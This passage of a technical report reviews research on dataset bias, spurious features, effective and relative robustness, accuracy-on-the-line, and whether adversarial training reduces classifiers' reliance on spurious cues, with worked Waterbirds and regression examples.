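# Do robustness techniques address dataset bias, and can they yield models that transfer to unseen domains?

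## What dataset bias, unseen domains and robustness mean

To train a machine learning model, people collect examples such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, label each one, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Dataset bias is a pattern in the examples that comes from how people collected them and need not hold elsewhere. For instance, Torralba and Efros noted in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that almost every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right. A model trained on those pictures could treat a right-facing handle as part of what makes a mug.

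"Elsewhere" usually means another domain, which is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one image style or one genre of text. A domain is unseen if nobody used its data to train the model or to choose between candidate models. Robustness techniques are ways of training a model, or of assembling its data, that aim to keep the model accurate when the inputs change.

Dataset bias is also distinct from social bias, which is prejudice or stereotyping about groups of people. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, give the example of a collection of indoor furniture images, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the visual world very poorly.

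### Measuring the bias

The most direct test is to train on one dataset and test on another. Torralba and Efros did this with six image datasets, training a classifier on each to pick out pictures that contain cars. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the pictures with cars rank above the rest. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the other five. The one trained on Caltech-101, a set of single objects in the centre of the frame, fell from 96.9 to 26.7. Scores dropped even though most of the datasets took their images from the internet. Torralba and Efros attributed the drop to the kinds of scene each team had selected, photographers' habits, inconsistent labels, and a narrow choice of "not a car" examples.

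They also trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve datasets an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, no classifier could beat chance. Theirs was right 39% of the time, when chance was 8%. When they cropped the images to show only cars, accuracy across five datasets was still 61%, when chance was 20%.

Liu and He repeated the game with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for chance and an average of 45.4% for twenty volunteers with a machine learning background. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into three pseudo-datasets. The network could memorise a small training set but scored at chance on new images, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

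Researchers disagree about what the differences are. Liu and He argued that the network had picked up something about content, because accuracy stayed high after they blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to image resolution instead. The datasets differ in the original size of their images, and resizing an image to the network's fixed input size leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. When they gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned at least 74% of them to DataComp. One network's accuracy fell from 84% to 71% when every image was first shrunk to the same smaller size. When they clustered the images by content, without using the dataset labels, the clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images.

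The datasets clearly contain resolution traces, but the further claim that little difference in content remains is less certain. An accuracy of 71% is still twice chance, and clustering groups images by whatever varies most among them, which may not be what separates the datasets. The dispute matters less for a model that will be used elsewhere, because a resolution trace that happens to correlate with a label can mislead the model as badly as a difference in content can.

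Medical images show the same pattern. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to tell four public chest X-ray collections apart, and it reached 99.3%. It still reached 99.0% when it saw only the heart and lung tissue, and 88.6% when it saw only the outlines of the organs. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used the same four collections to test both whether networks could tell them apart and whether networks trained on one worked on the others. One network, trained on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, scored 0.94 on images from that hospital, using a diagnostic measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.81 on images from a clinical centre in Maryland, 0.65 on images from Stanford and 0.58 on images from Boston. Part of this drop may come from the labels,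 since different software extracted them from the radiologists' reports at different sites.

### Why ordinary training uses any cue that predicts

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, it searches for the model f with the lowest average loss:

minimize over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the label. If the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them. The sum doesn't depend on why a feature of the input is associated with a label, so training favors any feature that lowers the average loss on the sample, whether or not the association holds elsewhere.

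When several cues predict the label, neural networks also tend to rely on the simple ones, which are easier to learn, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Average accuracy does not reveal this reliance, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cues.

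A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every domain under consideration, such as the shape of the horse. A spurious feature, such as the copyright tag, predicts the label in the training sample but does not determine it. In the literature, "invariant" and "causal" features are usually core features, and "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans" behaviour both mean relying on spurious ones.

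### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a dataset that makes the problem easy to quantify. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is spurious. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. That leaves about 240 mismatched birds among 4,795 training images. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

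We can compare a classifier that uses only the background with an imaginary one that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on either background.

| Accuracy on | Background only | Bird only |
|---|---|---|
| Data like the training set | 95% | 90% |
| Birds on the matching background | 100% | 90% |
| Birds on the mismatched background | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 90% |

The background classifier is the better of the two on the training sample, and letting a model use both cues does not improve on it. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the cues err independently. The background is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and the bird cue 9 times, so when they disagree, the odds favour the background by 19 to 9. The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore always follows the background, and optimisation that works as intended leads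 to the same predictions as the classifier that ignores the bird.

Real networks use more information from the bird than this, but they show the same pattern. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports an ERM model with 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 63.2% on its worst group, waterbirds on land backgrounds. The same kind of model fitted every training group perfectly, including the rare mismatched birds. Because there are so few of these exceptions, a network can presumably memorise them and still use the background to classify the rest.

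The 63.2% figure is a worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the examples into groups by label and spurious feature (four groups in Waterbirds), measure accuracy within each, and report the lowest. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though its average accuracy is 95%. Somebody has to identify the spurious feature beforehand, so the measure does not capture biases that nobody thought to label.

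### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways a spurious feature can change between the training data and a new domain. In a correlation shift, the feature takes the same values but its relation to the label changes. In Waterbirds, for example, the test set contains the same kinds of background as the training set, but a water background no longer helps predict the type of bird. In a diversity shift, the new domain contains kinds of input that were absent from training. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of object recognition when the images change from cartoons to sketches.

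Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Write p for the training distribution, q for the new one, z for the features that do not determine the label, and y for the label. Then:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, taken over values of z that occur in only one of the two domains

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, taken over values of z that occur in both

Correlation shift and diversity shift each range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain. For a version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of each bird, the probability that a bird matches its background falls from 0.95 to 0.5, which gives a correlation shift of 0.45. If only the background type varies, the diversity shift is zero.

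The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. A training set that includes some birds on mismatched backgrounds contains evidence that the background is unreliable, but a training set of cartoons contains no evidence about sketches. Similarly, Torralba and Efros noted that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family sedan from the side. When Ye and colleagues tested methods designed for new domains, most beat ERM on no more than one of the two kinds of shift.

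### Two overworked words

Researchers use "adversarial" to mean three different things. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training input, within a fixed limit ε called the attack budget, to raise the model's loss as much as possible. The model then trains on the altered inputs. The alterations are usually too small for a person to notice.

Domain-adversarial training changes the main network's internal features rather than its inputs. A second network learns to predict from those features which domain an example came from, much as in the game Name That Dataset. The main network learns features that make this prediction fail.

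Adversarial data collection changes the dataset itself. People or programs search for examples that current models get wrong, either by writing new sentences or by selecting from existing data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, repeatedly removing regions from 40 tables of data to find the ones that models trained on the remaining data predict worst. A result about one of these practices is not evidence about the others.

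"Transfer" has two senses. Direct transfer means using a model in a new domain without training it there, as Torralba and Efros did with their car classifiers. Fine-tuning transfer means training all or part of an already trained model further on labelled data from the new task.

Success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on dataset bias. Liu and He took a network trained only to identify which dataset an image came from, froze it, and trained a single new layer on top to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. It reached 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 76.7% for a standard method of learning general image features. Training only to detect dataset bias had therefore given the network features that helped with a different task.

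### Two separate questions

This report asks whether robustness techniques reduce a model's reliance on dataset bias, and whether the resulting models transfer directly to domains that played no part in their training or selection. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other.

A model can stop using one spurious feature and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. A Waterbirds classifier that ignores the background entirely may still misclassify drawings of birds, or even other species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after changing the composition of the smallest groups, which in Waterbirds meant changing the mix of species. One method, progressive data expansion, had excellent worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% on the altered data.

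A model can also do well in a new domain while relying on the bias just as much, because the bias may hold there too. The background classifier would score 95% in any country where 95% of birds keep to their usual habitat. The new test may also be easier. In Torralba and Efros's experiments, the classifier trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere. Two easy datasets account for all of that gain, and on the other three it did worse than on ImageNet. Because raw accuracy in a new domain can mislead in this way, researchers have one reason to also measure effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

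## How transfer to an unseen domain is measured

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical classifiers. The first is 80% accurate on its standard test set, which comes from the same source as its training data, and 75% accurate on a test set from a different source. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for the new data, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first's drops by only 5. If a robustness technique had produced the second model, its one-point lead on the new data might simply reflect its higher accuracy in general.

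The size of the drop in accuracy is not a good measure either, because it varies among ordinary models with their standard accuracy. A small drop may be normal at a given level of accuracy, so Taori and colleagues compared each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of f is:

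ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique, plotted their shifted accuracy against their standard accuracy, and fitted a straight line. They first replaced each accuracy x with its log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and the raw relationship bends as it nears that limit. So:

log-odds of β(x) = a · (log-odds of x) + b

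where a and b come from the fit. Suppose the line predicts 68% for ordinary models with a standard accuracy of 80%, and 79% for those at 90%. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3. These values depend on the pair of test sets and on which models count as ordinary.

A model can have high effective robustness but low accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on blurred photographs had an effective robustness of 1.3 points on the shifted test set ImageNetV2, compared with 1.1 for the most accurate model in the study. But the ResNet-50 classified only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, while the most accurate model classified 88.3% correctly.

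Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. It compares a model f′ trained with a technique to the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful technique should make both ρ and τ positive.

### The 2020 baseline

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were synthetic: software had altered existing images by adding noise, blur, fog, artistic styles or adversarial perturbations. The rest, called natural shifts, used unaltered images. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new test set collected by following the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Two others consist of video frames. People had checked the labels on these images, so an ideal classifier should lose very little accuracy on them.

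Models' accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted their accuracy on test sets collected in a new way. A line fitted to ordinary models' accuracy on both explained nearly all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet, and 83% on the test set where it fit worst. Most robustness techniques left models on or near this line.

The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, though the gains were small and inconsistent. The best of these models gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but one trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet. This changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness, so more images of the same kind did not help, at least at that scale.

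Robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some pairings had higher correlations, such as 0.84 between accuracy under adversarial attack and effective robustness on one of the tests that compare neighbouring video frames, perhaps because both involve small changes to an image.

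One adversarially trained model was also an exception on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7. The claim that robustness techniques do not help with natural shifts is therefore too broad. The study also included no models trained with group reweighting or with methods that learn from several labelled domains.

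### How robustness can rise while accuracy falls

Adversarial training gave the most confusing results. The neighbouring-frame tests count a video as correct only if the model classifies every one of a set of similar frames correctly. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. On YTBB-Robust, the averages were 4.9 and −0.7.

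The first pair of averages covers all the adversarially trained models, while the second covers only those based on ResNet-50, for which Taori and colleagues had an ordinary version to compare them with. The ResNet-50 models alone had an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points.

If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the line, then acc₂(f) = β(acc₁(f)), and the two measures are related by:

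τ(f′) = ρ(f′) + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

The part in brackets is the change in shifted accuracy that we would expect from the change in standard accuracy alone. Subtraction gives its approximate value:

| Points, ResNet-50 models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change from lower standard accuracy | −12.8 | −4.6 |
| Effective robustness | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness | −8.5 | −0.7 |

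Adversarial training made the networks worse at recognising objects in general. One scored 62.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between frames than other equally inaccurate models, but the advantage was too small to make up for their lower initial accuracy.

Someone choosing a model should care about τ, while ρ better indicates whether the technique changed how the model responds to the shift. Neither measure directly shows whether the model has stopped using a spurious feature.

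### Shape, texture and frequency

Another approach is to measure which cues a model uses and check whether they explain its performance on other data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) did this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50 models that used only ImageNet images and differed only in training method. In the paper, "bias" means a model's preference for one kind of cue, which is separate from dataset bias.

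To measure shape bias, Gavrikov and Keuper used images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 0.96, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. Gavrikov and Keuper also removed either the fine detail (high frequencies) or the broad patterns (low frequencies) from images and measured how accurate the models remained. In a third test, they added noise at different levels of detail to find the critical band, the range in which noise reduces accuracy most.

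They then compared these preferences with accuracy on four kinds of test: images similar to ImageNet, corrupted or unusually hard images, changes of concept such as sketches and paintings, and adversarial attacks. No single preference explained accuracy on all four.

- **Shape:** Models with more shape bias were less accurate on ImageNet-like images. Among models without adversarial training, shape bias went with moderately better recognition of sketches and other changes of concept. Among adversarially trained models, those with a shape bias near 0.5 did best on these images.
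- **Low frequencies:** Across all 48 models, reliance on broad patterns correlated only with resistance to attacks.
- **High frequencies:** Models that could use fine detail did better on everything except attacks, although the gains levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.
- **Critical band:** A narrower band went with better accuracy on ImageNet-like and corrupted images but less resistance to attacks. There were many outliers.

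The result for high frequencies is odd, because people can hardly recognise an image from its fine detail alone. Gavrikov and Keuper warned that dataset bias might explain it, since the test sets could share high-frequency shortcuts with ImageNet. They thought this unlikely across so many different test sets, but could not rule it out.

Their study compared the preferences with raw accuracy, not effective robustness. Standard ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.79 with average accuracy on the other tests, excluding adversarial attacks and one set of artificially stylised images. Some of the apparent effects of shape or frequency may therefore come from differences in general accuracy. Still, the results suggest that making a model's preferences more like a person's does not reliably make it transfer.

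### Why accuracies often fall on a line

Effective robustness is only useful if ordinary models' shifted accuracy can be predicted from their standard accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often can. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. For satellite images from later years, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 98.4% of the variation across 162 models. For CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for a popular collection of small images, it explained 99.5% across 1,060 models. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved models along the line but not off it.

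Miller and colleagues offered a simple model of why this happens. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in each class form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and spread σ in d dimensions. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new domain, let the centre become y(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and let the spread become sσ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the new accuracy gives:

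Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/s) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/(sσ)) · θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope a/s, the same for every classifier. Only the second term differs between classifiers of equal standard accuracy. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is typically close to zero, at about 1/√d.

This argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If an adversary picks Δ after seeing the classifiers, θ·Δ can be large. Pretraining on other data can also provide information about Δ and lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the trend for wildlife camera photographs but not for satellite images.

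The trend also breaks if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, it explained 93%.

The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, which involves finding tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with a standard accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. With that much spread, a fitted line is a poor predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. A technique could appear to gain or lose 20 points because of an unrelated choice, such as the starting network.

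### When the line slopes downward

A correlation shift is a change in exactly the kind of feature that models tend to learn, so we should not expect it to behave like a random direction. The two imaginary Waterbirds classifiers from the previous section show what can happen. Suppose a model follows the background on a random fraction w of images and the bird on the rest. Its accuracy on data like the training set (acc₁) and on the balanced test set (acc₂) is then:

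acc₁ = 90 + 5w  and  acc₂ = 90 − 40w  (in percent)

Each point of standard accuracy that a classifier gains by using the background lowers its accuracy on the balanced test set by eight points. Effective robustness might not reflect this loss at all. If the ordinary models were spread along this downward line, the bird-only classifier would lie on it too and have an effective robustness of about zero, even though it beats the background-only classifier by 40 points on the balanced test set, an improvement that relative robustness would show.

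Choosing the candidate with the best standard accuracy would select the worst one for the new domain. This is one reason *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing between models.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced downward lines by combining spurious features with wrong labels. In one experiment, networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour partly predicted the label. They flipped some of the training labels and trained each network until it fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. They then tested it on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less strongly linked to the label. When few training labels were flipped, standard and shifted accuracy rose together, but when many were flipped, shifted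 accuracy fell as standard accuracy rose.

They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the region of the world was the spurious feature. The line again sloped downward when the networks fitted noisy labels completely. It sloped upward when the labels were clean. It also sloped upward, but less steeply, when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from fitting every label.

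A core feature cannot account for a wrong label, so to fit a mislabelled example, the model has to use irrelevant details that happen to set it apart. These details may do little harm on standard data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can overwhelm the core feature. Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that, under certain conditions, a lower bound on the error after the shift rises with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on standard data and lowered it on shifted data.

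In these experiments, a spurious feature without label noise was not enough to reverse the line. This is consistent with the Waterbirds calculation, where the bird cue is wrong 10% of the time, so using the background can correct errors. A network that can read clean digits almost perfectly can gain much less from using their colour.

### Benchmarks that cannot expose the bias

On standard benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are often more accurate in the unseen domain too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks lack the shifts that would reveal such features. They derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance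 on a spurious feature, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the pattern.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients in the training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model learned to rely on the tube. A test at a second hospital exposes this only if it includes enough untreated patients that the tube no longer reliably indicates the condition. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that a test in a new domain exposes reliance on a spurious correlation only if the correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak there.

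Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that an upward line is poor evidence that a model ignores spurious features. But a benchmark with an upward line can still show whether a model works in a particular new domain, which is this report's other question. If doctors will use the model at a hospital where the tube is still a useful cue, a good score there is valid, though it may not carry over to other hospitals.

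A positive correlation between standard and shifted accuracy can also hide failures within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for large groups of images on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total.

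Because the search looks for negative correlations, it might find them in any data. To check this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the final correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. They found a clearly negative trend in about half of a collection of online comments but only about 6% of PACS, where the new domain consists of sketches. This fits the distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift, since sketches mainly add an unfamiliar kind of image.

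A correlation of −0.60 shows the direction of the trend but not the size of the loss. Accuracy on the whole X-ray collection rises with standard accuracy, so the average gain on the other 23% of images must be more than three times the average loss on the 77%. The losses could therefore be small, but they may still matter to the affected patients. The selected images included a higher proportion of people with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

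### Whether one test set predicts another

Researchers often test a technique in one new domain and conclude that it generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 training examples from either SNLI or MNLI and tested the models on seven other datasets.

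Simply correlating the scores would be misleading, because a model that gets better at the task will tend to improve on all the test sets. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured each model repeatedly during training and fitted a curve predicting its score on each shifted test set from its score on the standard one. At each point they recorded the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

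eₜ(d) = score on test set d at step t − score predicted from the standard test at step t

This difference is calculated like effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from other stages of the model's own training instead of from other models. The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their differences. If it is strongly positive, the model tends to do better than expected on one test set when it does better than expected on the other.

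The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not show stronger correlations, and neither training dataset gave clearer results than the other.

The raw scores also show how much can depend on the choice of test. These are the average accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, where chance is 50%:

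| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (standard) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Testing only on SciTail would suggest that OPT transfers much better than OLMo2, while testing only on PAWS would suggest that OLMo2 transfers and OPT does not transfer at all.

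The experiment covers a single task, and the models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Some of them may have been pretrained on the test data. The partial correlations also describe fluctuations within training runs, so they do not directly show whether a robustness technique that helps on one test set will help on another. But they undermine the usual assumption that it will. A gain on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on superficial cues, is evidence about the particular cues in HANS. A broader claim needs several test sets with different kinds of shift, and the separate results are more informative than their average.

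All these measures require labelled examples from the new domain, which can be expensive to obtain. Several methods instead estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, for example from how confident the model is in its answers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will read its X-rays therefore still needs experts to label some of them.

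## Adversarial training and reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training is the usual defence against changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but make a neural network misclassify it. It reduces a network's reliance on some spurious features but increases it on others, even though teaching a network to ignore meaningless details might be expected to counter dataset bias by leaving fewer accidental cues to rely on.

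### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Instead of the average loss on the original examples, it minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change to each example can cause:

minimize over θ:  E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, δ is the change to the input x, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

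S usually contains every change whose size is at most the attack budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value in the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1 if we scale them that way. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an attack can change every value by up to 0.016. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, it can change every value by about 0.008, or change only nine values by the full range.

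No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's values, which shows how to change each value to raise the loss.
3. Take a step in that direction. For an ℓ∞ attack, every value moves up or down by the same amount α, so x becomes Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)). The projection Π returns any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed one.
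4. Repeat for a few steps, then update the network's weights on the altered image with its original label.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were similar, which suggests that PGD usually gets near the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and more than 89% of handwritten digits.

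This protection covers only the changes in S. Replacing the land behind a bird with water changes an image far more than any of these budgets allow, so the objective can affect reliance on the background only indirectly.

### Fragile features are not the same as spurious ones

The hope that adversarial training would also remove spurious features draws on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that networks are vulnerable to attack because they use patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Take a feature f, which assigns a number to each input, and a label y of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

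E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust features and fragile ones, which are useful but not robust, because both lower the loss. Adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile features because the attack can change them to indicate the wrong label.

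To show that fragile features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% by chance. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify the test images. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

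It is tempting to conclude that fragile features are spurious and that adversarial training removes both at once. The experiment does not support that step. Ilyas and colleagues described the fragile features as generalising well, but they tested this on images from the same collection. A fragile feature could be a real property of cats that happens to be faint, or an accident of how someone collected the pictures, and CIFAR-10's own test set cannot distinguish the two. Nor does anything in the definition of a robust feature require it to be a core one. In a bird classifier, the four combinations might look like this:

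| | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Outline of the bird | Large area of water behind it |
| Fragile | Fine pattern of the feathers | Faint trace of the image's original resolution |

Adversarial training acts against the bottom row. To reduce reliance on dataset bias, a method has to act against the right-hand column.

### How an attack can make a spurious feature worth using

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They began with a linear regression problem in which the target Y depends only on the core features and random noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known.

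Suppose an attack can change the features X by at most ε in the ℓp norm. The most it can change the prediction is ε‖θ‖q, where θ is the list of weights and q is the dual norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖q is the ordinary length of the weight vector. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack always pushes the prediction further from the target, so the squared error on one example becomes:

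(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖q)²

If the features and the noise are Gaussian, the average absolute error is c₁σ, where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack and c₁² = 2/π. Expanding the square and averaging gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)², with c₂ = 1 − c₁²

The model can therefore lower its loss either by predicting more accurately, which reduces σ, or by choosing weights with a smaller norm.

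In a simple case, the target equals the core feature exactly, the core feature and one spurious feature each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and ε = 1. Ordinary training would put all the weight on the core feature and make no errors. The table compares this weighting with others.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Squared error, no attack | Loss, ℓ2 attack | Loss, ℓ∞ attack | Squared error if the correlation falls to 0 |
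|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.17), spurious feature tripled in scale | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

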